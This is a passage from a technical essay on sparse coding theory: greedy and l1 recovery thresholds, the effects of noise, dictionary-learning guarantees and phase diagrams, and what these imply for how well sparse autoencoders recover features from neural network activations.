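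In their experiments, the stopping rule also mattered. With 125 dimensions and 40 active Gaussian features, OMP recovered 119 of 200 codes when it stopped after exactly 40 steps. When it continued until it had reconstructed the activation, it recovered all 200. It chose some wrong atoms, never more than a quarter of k, but later refits set their coefficients to zero.

### Why uneven magnitudes help greedy methods

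Suppose an activation contains three active features, and a fourth feature is inactive. Each pair of active directions has an inner product of −0.3, and the inactive direction has an inner product of 0.3 with each active one. If all three active features have magnitude 1, the activation's projection is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 onto each active direction and 0.9 onto the inactive one, so greedy selection picks the inactive direction first.

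Suppose the magnitudes are now 6, 2.5 and 1. The projections onto the active atoms are 4.95, 0.4 and −1.55, and the projection onto the inactive atom is 2.85. Greedy selection correctly picks the strongest feature and removes everything that its atom can explain. The projection is then 1.89 for the second feature and 1.37 for the inactive one, so the next choice is also correct. In the last step, the third feature is chosen because its projection is 0.74 and the inactive one's is 0.56. The first round alone would have suggested that the third feature was inactive or negative, because it becomes visible only after the two stronger features are removed.

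ℓ1 minimisation treats these two codes alike, whatever other atoms the dictionary contains, because their signs are the same. OMP could still repair its mistake in the equal case. If no further atom gets in the way, it adds the three correct atoms in the next three steps, and the refit then sets the wrong one to zero. It needs four steps for this, so a rule that stops it after three would prevent the repair.

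Herzet and colleagues prove a guarantee based on this effect. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms. OMP recovers every code with k active features in k steps if μ < 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/5 for three features. If each magnitude is more than twice the next largest, μ < 1/k is enough, or 1/3 for three features. The example above has μ = 0.3, which lies between the two bounds. No assumption about the magnitudes can raise the second bound further, because for some dictionaries with μ = 1/k, OMP fails on every code that uses a particular set of features.

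This guarantee explains the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in large problems. With 20 active features, magnitudes that more than halve from one feature to the next would have to span a factor of over 500,000. (The requirement is weaker when μ is well below 1/k.) A more useful rough calculation, for random directions, compares the strongest feature not yet found with the interference from the other features in each projection. The interference has a standard deviation of about the length of the remaining code divided by √n. The table shows this comparison for Sturm's setting at ρ = 0.3, where 65 of the 400 features are active in 217 dimensions, assuming the interference is independent noise at every step.

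| Active features already found | Equal magnitudes | Laplacian magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| The strongest fifth | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| The strongest half | 2.6 | 4.9 |

The largest interference among the 335 inactive features is typically about 3 standard deviations. Equal magnitudes stay below that level until greedy selection is well past halfway, so it depends on interference that happens to boost the right atoms. Laplacian magnitudes stay above that level throughout. The strongest fifth of them make up 78% of the code's squared length, compared with 20% when magnitudes are equal, so removing them eliminates most of the interference that hides the rest.

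### The best possible decoder

Greedy selection can exceed the ℓ1 threshold, but no method can do better than n = k, or ρ = 1, when the values are continuous. *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2011) assigns a probability to every code that reproduces the activation, using a model in which each entry is zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. It proves that in large systems nearly all the probability falls on the true code whenever n is greater than k. This holds even if the true magnitudes are not Gaussian, so without noise the ideal decoder does not need to know their distribution.

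Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly in a large problem. Belief propagation approximates them by passing estimates back and forth between features and measurements, and its threshold does depend on the magnitudes. Suppose 400 of 1,000 features are active with Gaussian values. ℓ1 minimisation needs about 750 dimensions by the formula in the previous section, belief propagation needs about 590, and the ideal limit is 400. If the active values are ±1 but belief propagation still assumes they are Gaussian, it has almost no advantage over ℓ1 minimisation.

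Below its threshold, belief propagation gets stuck on a wrong answer that scores better than all its neighbours but worse than the true code. Krzakala and colleagues compare this with a liquid that stays liquid below its freezing point because no crystal has started to form. They solve the problem with a matrix that gives one block of features extra measurements. The algorithm recovers that block first, and the solution spreads from there. *Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (2011) applies the same idea using random matrices whose large entries lie in a band around the diagonal. Interpretability researchers cannot use this method, because the network already determines the dictionary.

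If the values are discrete, the ideal limit drops below k. Suppose three features can each be 0 or 1, and the only measurement is y = x₁ + 2x₂ + 4x₃. Each of the eight possible codes gives a different whole number from 0 to 7, so one dimension is enough for three active features. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* shows that, in general, the smallest possible δ equals the information dimension of the code's entries, which is the average number of extra bits needed to describe an entry for each extra bit of precision. An inactive entry needs none and a continuous active one needs one, so the average is k/m and the limit is n = k. Discrete values need no extra bits once the precision is high enough to tell them apart, so their information dimension is zero.

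This possibility has little practical value for neural networks. Extending the example to 100 features would require a measurement accurate to one part in 2¹⁰⁰, and any realistic noise would destroy the information. Noise also reduces how much a better decoder can help. In their longer paper, *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (2012), Krzakala and colleagues find that as noise grows, the region where belief propagation falls short of the optimum shrinks and eventually disappears.

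### Noise removes small features first

Small magnitudes have been harmless or helpful so far, but they become a problem with noise, even when all the atoms are at right angles and the features do not interfere. In that case, the solution to the penalised problem for nonnegative codes is to project the activation onto each atom, subtract λ, and set negative results to zero. If the noise in each projection has standard deviation σ and there are 4,000 features, λ has to be about 3.5σ to keep all but about one of the inactive features at zero. This also sets any active feature with a magnitude well below 3.5σ to zero.

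Suppose the average magnitude is 10σ. If all magnitudes are equal, almost every active feature is kept. If they follow an exponential distribution, which is the nonnegative half of a Laplacian, about 30% of the active features are lost. Lowering λ would keep some of them, but it would also let in many inactive features, because those are far more numerous.

When the directions overlap, the penalty causes a further difficulty. It shrinks every active feature by roughly λ, and the missing parts leak onto the inactive atoms. For random directions this leakage has a standard deviation of about λ√(k/(n − k − 1)). An inactive feature stays at zero only if its leakage is below λ, and the largest of m − k such leakages is about √(2 ln(m − k)) standard deviations. This gives the condition

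n > 2k ln(m − k) + k + 1

Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* proves that a threshold of this kind is sharp for Gaussian dictionaries. In large problems, the penalised method finds exactly the right set of active features with near certainty above the threshold and almost always fails below it. For 100 active features out of a million, the threshold is about 2,860 dimensions, compared with about 1,310 for signed codes without noise, so identifying the exact set under noise more than doubles the requirement. The formula contains no magnitudes, but it covers only the exclusion of inactive features. The active features must also be strong enough to survive the shrinkage, which requires a separate condition on their minimum magnitude.

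The ℓ1 threshold is therefore independent of feature magnitudes only in the limit of no noise and no penalty. ISTA and FISTA normally run with a positive penalty λ, so even when they are given the true dictionary and run to convergence, they can miss weak features at sparsities well below the threshold curve.

### Partial recovery above the threshold

Magnitudes also affect what ℓ1 minimisation returns when exact recovery fails. In the three-direction example from the first section, if the true signed code is (1, a, 0) with a between 0 and 1, ℓ1 minimisation returns (1 − a, 0, −a). This is almost completely wrong when a is close to 1, but when a is close to 0 the strong feature is nearly intact and the error is tiny.

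Xu and Tang (2010), in *On the Scaling Law for Compressive Sensing and its Applications*, prove a general version for random dictionaries. They let k exceed the threshold by a small fraction ε, run ℓ1 minimisation, and ask how many of the truly active features are among the k largest entries of the result. They treat the strongest features, few enough to lie below the threshold, as a recoverable code and the remaining weak ones as a disturbance. The total error is at most a fixed multiple of the disturbance's size. If the weak features are very weak, this error can push only a small share of the active features out of the k largest entries.

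The bound on the share of active features lost depends on the density of magnitudes at zero. If the density is positive there, as it is for Gaussian and Laplacian values, the share lost is at most of order √ε. If the density is zero there but rises linearly from zero, the bound is of order ∛ε. At 1% above the threshold (ε = 0.01), these are 0.10 and 0.22, each multiplied by an unknown constant. The theorem gives no guarantee for equal magnitudes. These are upper bounds for small ε, so they don't show how quickly recovery deteriorates further above the threshold.

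Because the first result is mostly right, a second pass can improve it. Xu and Tang run ℓ1 minimisation again with a heavier penalty on every feature outside the top k. They prove that when the distribution of magnitudes has enough density near zero, the two passes recover codes exactly at sparsities slightly above the ordinary threshold. But Sturm tested a reweighted method that differs in its details, and it did surprisingly badly on Laplacian codes for reasons he could not explain.

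A sharp threshold can look gradual in dictionary learning experiments because recovery can be partial. The share of trials in which the whole code is correct will drop suddenly near the curve, but the share of active features found may decline slowly when magnitudes vary widely, even if both results come from the same ℓ1 solver.

### Error criteria that hide missing features

Many experiments count a code as recovered if its relative error is below a cut-off, often 1%. In the example above with a = 0.005, ℓ1 minimisation returns (0.995, 0, −0.005). The relative error is about 0.9%, so this code counts as recovered, even though one of the two active features is set to zero and the inactive third feature is given a nonzero value.

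Sturm works out how bad this can get. If one feature has magnitude α and the other k − 1 have magnitude β, a method can miss all the weaker ones and still pass a relative error cut-off of c whenever

α²/β² ≥ (1 − c²)(k − 1)/c²

With 10 active features and a 1% cut-off, this requires α to be about 300 times β. Such a code is unusual, but less extreme distributions cause smaller versions of the problem. For exponential magnitudes, a method could miss the weakest 8% of active features with an error of only 1%. At a 10% error, which means explaining 99% of the code's squared length, it could miss the weakest 35%. With equal magnitudes, a method can't miss any features and stay within a 1% cut-off unless k is at least 10,000.

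In Sturm's experiments, the choice of criterion visibly changed the results for five of the fifteen algorithms on the four distributions with the most values near zero. It made almost no difference for ±1 values and two of the two-humped distributions. The criterion also matters for real language models, where researchers can measure only how well an SAE reconstructs activations. If the atoms are close to orthogonal, the reconstruction error roughly equals the error in the code, so an SAE can explain 99% of the variance and still miss many weak features.

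### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

A ReLU encoder whose weights are the atoms and whose bias is minus the threshold computes exactly the first round of approximate message passing for nonnegative codes. It doesn't run the later rounds, which would reduce the remaining interference.

We can estimate what one round achieves with the true dictionary in an example with 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 features in random directions and 20 active features with an average magnitude of 1. As in the noise example, a threshold of 3.5 standard deviations excludes all but about one inactive feature, but the disturbance now comes from the other active features. If the magnitudes are equal, the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the threshold is about 0.5 and practically every active feature passes. If the magnitudes are exponentially distributed, a few strong features add a lot of interference,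 which raises the standard deviation to 0.2 and the threshold to 0.7. About half the active features then fall below the threshold.

Spread-out magnitudes therefore make recovery worse for this encoder even without noise, whereas they help greedy selection. The encoder also fails far below the curve. At about 80 active features of equal magnitude, its threshold rises to that magnitude and it misses half of them, whereas ℓ1 minimisation would typically recover all active features up to about 365.

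A TopK encoder doesn't shrink the values it keeps, and its cut-off adapts to each input. But it ranks the projections only once, so it drops a weak active feature whenever interference gives some inactive feature a larger projection.

These estimates follow from the definitions when the encoder's weights are the true atoms. They are only an analogy for a trained encoder, because its weights can differ from the atoms in ways that cancel some of the interference, and each feature can have its own bias. A trained encoder still seems likely to lose weak features first, but the numbers will probably be different.

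Some SAEs replace the encoder's single pass with matching pursuit, a greedy method. Given the true dictionary, we expect this encoder to handle uneven magnitudes better than equal ones, and possibly to exceed the ℓ1 threshold. But the experiments above used OMP, which refits all its values after choosing each atom. Plain matching pursuit leaves earlier values unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong atom in one step as OMP can. If the encoder also stops after a fixed number of atoms, it is closer to the version of OMP that recovered 119 of 200 codes than to the one that recovered all 200.

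Neither comparison covers how the atoms are learned. A feature that is usually weak contributes little to the reconstruction loss, so training is less likely to learn an atom for it. If the dictionary has no atom for the feature, a better encoder cannot recover it.

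## Theory when the dictionary must be learned as well

Every method in the previous two sections used the true dictionary, so each sample (one activation) was a separate problem and extra samples didn't help. A sparse autoencoder has to estimate the dictionary from activations alone, so the number of samples, N, matters as well as δ and ρ.

Counting gives a minimum for N. The activations contain nN numbers, while the learner has to find nm numbers for the dictionary and kN nonzero values for the codes. It can recover both only if nN is at least nm + kN, which is the same as

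N ≥ m / (1 − ρ)

With 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 features and 100 active at once, the minimum is 4,445 samples.

Learning the dictionary also makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two perfect solutions is also perfect. Here, swapping two atoms in the true dictionary, along with their values in the codes, gives a second solution that reproduces the activations perfectly. But the average of the two solutions has two identical atoms midway between the true pair, and it fails to reproduce most activations that use either feature. Without convexity, a method that improves its solution in small steps can get stuck on a wrong dictionary, however many samples it has.

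### When the data determine the dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that sparse data can determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its atoms. They assume that no two codes with at most k active features produce the same activation, which they call the spark condition. Almost every dictionary meets it when 2k is at most n, so ρ can be as high as ½. The three directions in the plane violate it when two features can be active, because φ₁ + φ₂ = −φ₃.

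The proof uses the subspaces spanned by sets of k atoms. All activations with the same k active features lie in one such subspace. Any k activations lie in some k-dimensional subspace, but if magnitudes are random, k + 1 of them do so only when they use the same features. Suppose we have k + 1 samples for every possible combination of k features, and a second dictionary with m atoms also reproduces each sample using at most k atoms. This dictionary has no more combinations than the true one, and none of its subspaces can hold more than k + 1 samples. Each must therefore hold exactly the samples from one true combination, so the two dictionaries have the same subspaces. Two subspaces that share all but one atom intersect in the span of the shared atoms. Repeating this step gives smaller subspaces until only single atoms remain.

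The intersections can identify individual features only if the active features occur in varied combinations. If features 1 and 2 are always active together, no intersection separates them, however many samples we collect. We could replace φ₁ and φ₂ with φ₁ + φ₂ and φ₁ − φ₂, and every code would still have at most k nonzero entries.

The theorem requires far more samples than anyone could collect. With k = 10 active features out of 100, it requires k + 1 samples for each combination of active features, or about 190 trillion in total. That number applies to random magnitudes and one fixed dictionary. Hillar and Sommer need k times the square of the number of combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁷ samples, for a single set of codes to work with every dictionary that meets the condition. Both numbers are sufficient but probably not necessary. They cite experiments in which fewer samples were enough,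 and leave open how far the bounds can be lowered.

For square dictionaries (m = n), the requirement is much smaller. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) prove in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that a constant times n log n random samples determine the dictionary. Very sparse codes need about that many just for every feature to be active at least once. The proof treats each feature's values across all samples as a sequence. Mixing two features gives a sequence with more nonzero values than either has alone, so the true features' sequences are the sparsest one can build from the data.

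These theorems would let us check a dictionary without knowing the ground truth. If their conditions hold, any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces every sample exactly, using at most k atoms per sample, must be the true one. This check does not apply to an SAE, because an SAE reconstructs samples only approximately and its number of atoms M is a guess.

Hillar and Sommer also give an example of a correct dictionary that looks meaningless. Researchers compressed 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half as many random measurements as pixels and ran sparse coding on the result. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like filters that sparse coding usually finds in images.

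### Algorithms with guarantees

Finding the dictionary may be hard even when only one fits the data. Spielman and colleagues turned their uniqueness proof into an algorithm for square dictionaries. It takes a weighted sum of each activation's entries and chooses the weights that minimize the total absolute value of these sums over all samples. It requires the sum to equal 1 on one chosen sample, which prevents all the weights from being zero. If the codes are sparse enough, the solution isolates a single feature, and repeating this with other samples finds the rest. The method can't work in superposition, because when more than n features point in general directions, no weighted sum of n entries can isolate one of them.

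The algorithm provably succeeds with up to order √n active features per sample and about n² log² n samples. It provably almost always fails above order √(n log n) active features, because a mixture of all the features active in the chosen sample then has a smaller total than any single feature. The simplest version also needs one feature in the chosen sample to be clearly larger than the rest, which happens with Gaussian magnitudes but not with equal ones. To handle equal magnitudes, a second version uses the sum of two samples, so that a feature active in both can be twice as large as the others.

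*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) extended such guarantees to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Its algorithm first tests whether two samples share a feature. Suppose each sample has k active features in n dimensions, with magnitudes of 1 and random signs. If two samples share no feature, their inner product is a sum of k² terms, one for each pair of atoms. For random directions, each term is typically about 1/√n in size, and with random signs the sum is typically about k/√n. A shared feature adds 1 or −1, so the test works only while k is well below √n. With n = 1,000, the sum without a shared feature is typically about 0.3 for 10 active features and 3 for 100.

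The algorithm then links samples that pass the test and searches the linked samples for groups that share one feature. Each sample belongs to k groups, one for each of its active features. Within a group, the activations vary most along the shared atom, which gives a first estimate of that atom for later rounds to refine. The proof requires active features to have magnitudes between 1 and a constant, so it excludes features that are often only barely active.

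*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) proves that alternating methods, which most people use in practice, can work. If the true codes were known, improving the dictionary would be a convex problem. They aren't, but when the learned atoms are close to the true ones, each update still points in roughly the right direction. The proof requires starting atoms within a distance of order 1/log n of the true ones. With the constant set to 1, that is about 0.14 at n = 1,000, or a cosine of 0.99. A random starting atom would have a cosine of only about 0.12 with the nearest of 4,000 true atoms, so the guarantee doesn't cover training from random weights. The paper uses a separate procedure, again based on pairs of samples, to find a good start.

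The table compares the three results. In both papers by Arora and colleagues, the largest inner product between two atoms is at most μ/√n, so μ here is √n times the μ of the previous section. The last column sets all constants to 1 and uses n = 1,000 and k = 10, with m = 1,000 in the first row and 4,000 in the others.

| Work | Dictionary | Proved up to k of order | Samples, up to constants | Example |
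|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | m = n | √n | n² log² n | 48 million |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | m > n allowed | √n/(μ log n), at most m^(2/5) | (m²/k² + mk²) log m | 4.6 million |
| Arora and colleagues (2015) | m up to a multiple of n | √n/(μ log n) | mk per step, times logarithms | 40,000 before logarithms |

Other algorithms from the same years reached only n^(1/4) or n^(1/6), which is about 6 or 3 active features at n = 1,000.

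### How far √n lies below the threshold

With 1,000 dimensions, √n is about 32 active features, so ρ is about 0.03. For 4,000 features with signed codes, the known-dictionary threshold is 267 active features, more than eight times as many. I compare against the signed threshold because these theorems assume values with mean zero. The gap widens as n grows, since the known-dictionary threshold is proportional to n at a fixed δ. With 4,096 dimensions and the same δ, √n is 64 and the threshold is about 1,090.

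The proved bounds are even lower once we include μ and the logarithm. Among 4,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.17, which makes μ about 5.3. Then √n/(μ log n) is 0.9, so unless the unknown constant is above 1, the theorems don't cover even one active feature at this size.

In both papers, Arora and colleagues nevertheless describe their limit as close to the best possible, even for a known dictionary. They compare it with worst-case guarantees for dictionaries with small inner products, which also stop at order √n, rather than with the typical-case curve.

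How much of the gap is real is harder to tell. Arora and colleagues remark in the 2015 paper that alternating methods do not seem to work much beyond their bound in practice either. On the other hand, they describe an algorithm by Barak and colleagues that works for k up to n^(1−γ), for any γ above zero, although it takes exponential time to reach a useful accuracy. In simulations by Spielman and colleagues with 10 to 60 dimensions and up to 10 active features, the best version of their algorithm solved almost everything except the cases with n = 10 and k of 6 or more. It therefore succeeded at some values of k above √n, but at such small sizes the constants matter too much to locate the limit. K-SVD, a popular alternating method, sometimes got stuck even on fairly sparse problems. (A later section covers larger experiments.)

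### Phase diagrams from statistical physics

Physicists have tried to calculate limits for dictionary learning on typical random data, like those the Donoho–Tanner curve gives for a known dictionary. They let n, m and N grow together at fixed ratios. They assume that the dictionary's directions are random, that each feature is active with probability k/m, and that active values are Gaussian with mean zero. They also assume that the learner knows these distributions and uses them optimally.

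*Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2013) and *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2013) reached similar results independently. *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* (Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues, 2014) then gave the full derivation. All three use the replica method, which finds the average of a logarithm by averaging whole-number powers of the quantity inside it and extending the resulting formula to the power zero. Nobody has proved in general that this extension is valid, and Kabashima and colleagues call their results conjectures.

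The calculations divide the problem into three regions. In the first, N is below m/(1 − ρ) or k is at least n, and recovering both the dictionary and the codes is impossible. The limit on N is the counting bound from the start of the section, but the physicists also predict that the ideal learner succeeds as soon as N exceeds it. In the second region, the data determine the answer, but the algorithms the physicists consider don't find it. An algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the dictionary gets stuck on a wrong solution, as belief propagation does with a known dictionary. In the third region, there are enough samples that the wrong solution disappears, and the calculations predict that message passing finds the true dictionary in a reasonable time.

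With 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 features, 400 of them active at once, recovery becomes possible in principle at about 3,330 samples and easy at about 7,700. The number of samples needed for easy recovery rises with the number of active features and becomes infinite at about 634. Belief propagation begins to fail at the same point when the dictionary is known.

| Limit with n = 1,000 and m = 2,000 | Active features |
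|---|---|
| √n | 32 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, known dictionary, signed codes | 385 |
| Belief propagation, known dictionary | 634 |
| Easy dictionary learning, as predicted | 634 |
| Dictionary and codes in principle, as predicted | 1,000 |

In this theory, learning the dictionary takes more samples but doesn't change the sparsity limit, as long as the inference is the same kind as with a known dictionary. A threshold for a known dictionary would then predict where dictionary learning fails, but it would be the threshold for belief propagation. The ℓ1 threshold is much lower, and the example with 400 active features already exceeds it.

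Sakata and Kabashima compare the ideal learner with one that knows only how many code entries are nonzero and minimises the reconstruction error. The second learner also needs a number of samples proportional to m, as they had earlier calculated, but it succeeds only on considerably sparser codes. Since SAEs don't know the distribution of magnitudes either, the ideal learner's limit is probably too optimistic for them.

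The theory also gives a minimum number of samples for a learner that starts with almost no information about the true dictionary. In the equations of Kabashima and colleagues, when there is no noise, each round of inference multiplies a tiny overlap between the learned and true dictionaries by nN/m². The overlap grows only if N is above m²/n, however sparse the codes are. For 4,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, this threshold is 16,000 samples, compared with 4,445 from the counting bound with 100 active features. Noise with the same variance as the signal would raise the threshold to 64,000.

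With 20% of features active at δ = 0.5, even noise with about 5% of the signal variance removes the sharp transition from the calculated error, which instead falls smoothly as N increases. Since real activations probably contain noise or many weak features, the theory doesn't necessarily predict a sharp threshold for them.

Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová tested their algorithm on an easier problem, where it starts with an approximate copy of the dictionary. In one test, with δ = 0.5, ρ = 0.4 and an error of about 10% in the copy, the results came close to the prediction for large systems. At this sparsity, ℓ1 minimisation would do very badly even with the exact dictionary. But their algorithm did not work when it had to learn the dictionary from scratch. Deviations from the theory became too large at the sizes they could run, so the tests did not confirm the prediction for dictionary learning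 itself.

### An error in the calculations

The predictions later turned out to be inexact. *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues, 2021) argues that the earlier replica calculations neglected correlations that matter even in infinitely large systems. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, who had made some of those calculations, co-wrote the paper. The first two orders of its series expansion give the result of Kabashima and colleagues, but the third adds a correction that does not vanish.

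The series is also a physics calculation without a full proof. Maillard and colleagues check it on a simpler problem with a known exact answer, in which all values are Gaussian and the learner only has to remove noise from the product of the dictionary and the codes. They credit a thesis by Schmidt with discovering that the earlier approximation gives the wrong error on this problem.

They don't recalculate the phase diagram for sparse codes, so we don't know how far its boundaries move. The counting bound still holds as a minimum, because it does not depend on the replica method. The location of the easy region and the claim that message passing follows the predicted error are much less certain. *Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (2021) develops another replica method that allows sparse codes. According to Maillard and colleagues, its formula is probably exact, but nobody had yet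 solved it numerically for the cases of interest. The agreement at 634 active features is therefore a plausible conjecture whose derivation has a known flaw.

### Learning directions without recovering codes

Learning isn't guaranteed to succeed below the known-dictionary threshold. Above it, ℓ1 minimisation would fail to recover typical codes even with a perfect learned dictionary, but a learner may still find the right directions, because errors in individual codes can average out over many activations. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 features, with 300 active, which is above the signed threshold of 267. If active values have variance 1, activations that contain feature 1 have variance of about 1.3 along its direction, φ₁, and an average of 0.3 in other directions. A standard random-matrix calculation shows that, with enough samples, the direction of greatest variance has a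 cosine of about 0.99 with φ₁. The cosine is still about 0.94 if half the activations in the collection don't contain the feature and are otherwise typical. A rough idea of which activations contain a feature is therefore enough to find its direction, without codes for the other 299 active features. The learner still needs a way to get that rough idea, and the pairwise test of Arora, Ge and Moitra doesn't work with 300 active features.

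When features are independent, a learner can do without codes entirely. Arora, Ge and Moitra point to algorithms for independent component analysis that provably learn dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions without assuming sparsity. To see how this is possible, project the activations onto a unit vector u and compute

mean of (u·y)⁴ − 3 × (mean of (u·y)²)²

The fourth cumulant of the data projected onto a unit vector u is zero for Gaussian data. For independent features with mean zero, it equals a constant times the sum of (u·φᵢ)⁴ over all features, where φᵢ is the direction of feature i. With 4,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is about 1 when u is a true atom and about 0.012 when u is a random direction, so one could find the atoms by searching for peaks. If k of the m features are active on average, k affects only the constant, which for Gaussian values is proportional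 to (k/m)(1 − k/m).

The method could work even with 1,200 features active in 1,000 dimensions, where no decoder can recover codes with continuous values. This is consistent with the impossible region in the phase diagram, which concerns recovering the dictionary and the codes together when the number of samples N is proportional to m. Fourth powers are noisy, so finding the peaks may take far more samples than that. Features in a real network are also unlikely to be independent, and dependence would add terms that can move the peaks.

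Averaging helps only if the errors are unrelated to the atoms. In the three-direction counterexample from the first section, every sample favours the same wrong dictionary, so more data doesn't help.

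## What theory says a sparse autoencoder can recover

Most of the algorithms discussed so far either solve an optimisation problem for each activation or improve their estimates over many rounds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead computes each code in a single pass. It learns its atoms by lowering a loss that measures reconstruction and sparsity, but not agreement with the true features. So even with unlimited data and perfect training, an SAE can fail to recover the true features, either because no encoder of its kind can compute the right codes or because a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the true one.

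### Why a single pass cannot be exact

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove that an SAE encoder cannot recover every sparse code in superposition, even when ℓ1 minimisation can. Their theorem covers all codes with at most k active features, for any k of 2 or more, and dictionaries with the restricted isometry property. They call the shortfall the amortisation gap and show that it is never zero.

The proof multiplies the encoder weights by the true dictionary to get an m × m matrix, W = W_enc Φ, whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the response of unit i to feature j. Since the activation has n entries, W has rank at most n. Suppose the codes are nonnegative and the encoder has no biases. When feature 1 is active alone with magnitude 1, unit 1 must output 1, so W₁₁ = 1. When features 1 and 2 are both active with magnitude 1, unit 1 must still output 1, so W₁₁ + W₁₂ = 1 and W₁₂ = 0. The same holds for every pair,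 so W must be the identity matrix. This is a contradiction, because the identity has rank m and m is greater than n.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt state without proof that the result extends to encoders with biases, and a short calculation confirms it. With a bias b₁, the two conditions become W₁₁ + b₁ = 1 and W₁₁ + W₁₂ + b₁ = 1, so W₁₂ is still zero. When only feature 2 is active, unit 1 must output zero, so b₁ can't be positive and W₁₁ is at least 1. W is therefore diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal, so it again has rank m. TopK and JumpReLU encoders don't change the values they keep, so the same contradiction arises when magnitudes vary.

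The argument holds only if every pair of features is sometimes active together. Suppose 2,000 features share 1,000 dimensions in pairs, where the two features in each pair point in opposite directions and are never active together. A ReLU encoder then recovers every code exactly, even with 1,000 features active. Language has many mutually exclusive concepts, so this exception could matter if networks store such concepts in opposite directions.

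Any error, however small, also counts as a gap under the theorem, which does not estimate the gap's size. The theorem is therefore compatible with earlier positive results for one-layer autoencoders, which O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt discuss. Those results show that the encoder finds the right active features with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated passes.

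### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study the size of the error in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They estimate each feature's value by the inner product of the activation with a fixed readout vector. Every estimate must be within ε of the true value, for every code with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that order k² log m dimensions are enough and that order (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. ℓ1 minimisation needs only order k log(m/k).

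The upper bound uses random directions whose inner products are all below ε/k, so the total interference stays below ε even if all k active features interfere with the same sign. For a million features with 10 active and ε = 0.5, this construction needs about 22,000 dimensions.

The lower bound is a quantitative version of the rank argument above. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. If n is too small, every large enough group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A counting argument then shows that at least 2k features interfere this strongly with a single other feature. At least k of them do so with the same sign, and activating those k together pushes the error above ε.

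Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to binary features, which the readout only has to classify as on or off. They conclude that adding a bias and an activation function does not help much. An SAE encoder that has to work on every sparse code therefore also needs roughly k² dimensions.

Typical codes are much easier to recover. In the earlier example with 4,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions and 20 active features of magnitude 1, the interference on an inactive feature is typically about 0.14. But if the 20 active features are the ones whose directions are closest to it, the interference is about 1.8, so the encoder would activate strongly for a feature that is absent. A guarantee for every code has to cover this case. For typical codes, interference grows only as √(k/n), so the number of dimensions needed is proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier estimate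 of about 80 active features for a simple encoder, against 365 for ℓ1 minimisation, is for typical codes. In practice, the number of dimensions a single-pass encoder needs lies between the typical and worst cases, and depends on how often features with similar directions are active together.

With its constant set to 1, the lower-bound formula gives 20,000 dimensions for a million features with 100 active, which matches the estimate by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in the first section. However, the proof requires the error tolerance ε to exceed k^(3/2) √(5/m), which is about 2.2 here. Since no feature value exceeds 1, a readout that always returned zero would meet that tolerance. The theorem therefore does not support the 20,000 figure, although it does apply with 10 active features, where ε only has to exceed 0.07.

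Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's readout vector can differ greatly from the feature's direction. They add one shared vector to all the feature directions and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the readout vectors. The feature directions can then be almost parallel to one another, and each almost perpendicular to its own readout vector, yet the readout still works. For an SAE, this means we should compare the decoder's atoms with the true features, because the encoder's weights may point elsewhere even when the encoder works well.

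### Recovery when features almost never overlap

Even with a useful encoder, training may not find the true atoms. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study a simplified SAE with encoder ReLU(Wy) and decoder Wᵀ, no biases and no sparsity penalty. Each feature is active independently with the same probability. They prove that as this probability goes to zero, setting W to Φᵀ minimises the reconstruction loss if no two true atoms have a positive inner product. They also state that this solution is unique up to order when M = m, but they work out the last step of that proof only for two orthogonal features.

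This is because almost every nonzero activation then contains only one feature, which projecting and clipping recovers exactly, as with the three directions in the plane.

Both conditions are very restrictive. In n dimensions, at most 2n directions can have no positive inner products with each other, so the theorem covers at most two features per dimension. The average number of active features must also be far below 1. At an average of 0.1, about 5% of nonzero activations contain more than one feature, and at an average of 1, about 42% do. With a known dictionary and 1,000 dimensions, ℓ1 minimisation can recover hundreds of active features, so this theorem does not provide a comparable threshold.

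Cui and colleagues also claim that Φᵀ remains optimal at any sparsity if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The three directions in the plane are a counterexample. If half the inputs contain one feature and half contain two, all with magnitude 1, then W = Φᵀ reconstructs single features exactly but pairs at half their length, and the average squared error is 0.125. Increasing the weights to make every reconstruction 20% longer reduces the error to 0.1. The published proof shows only that the reconstruction errors average to zero, which does not establish a minimum.

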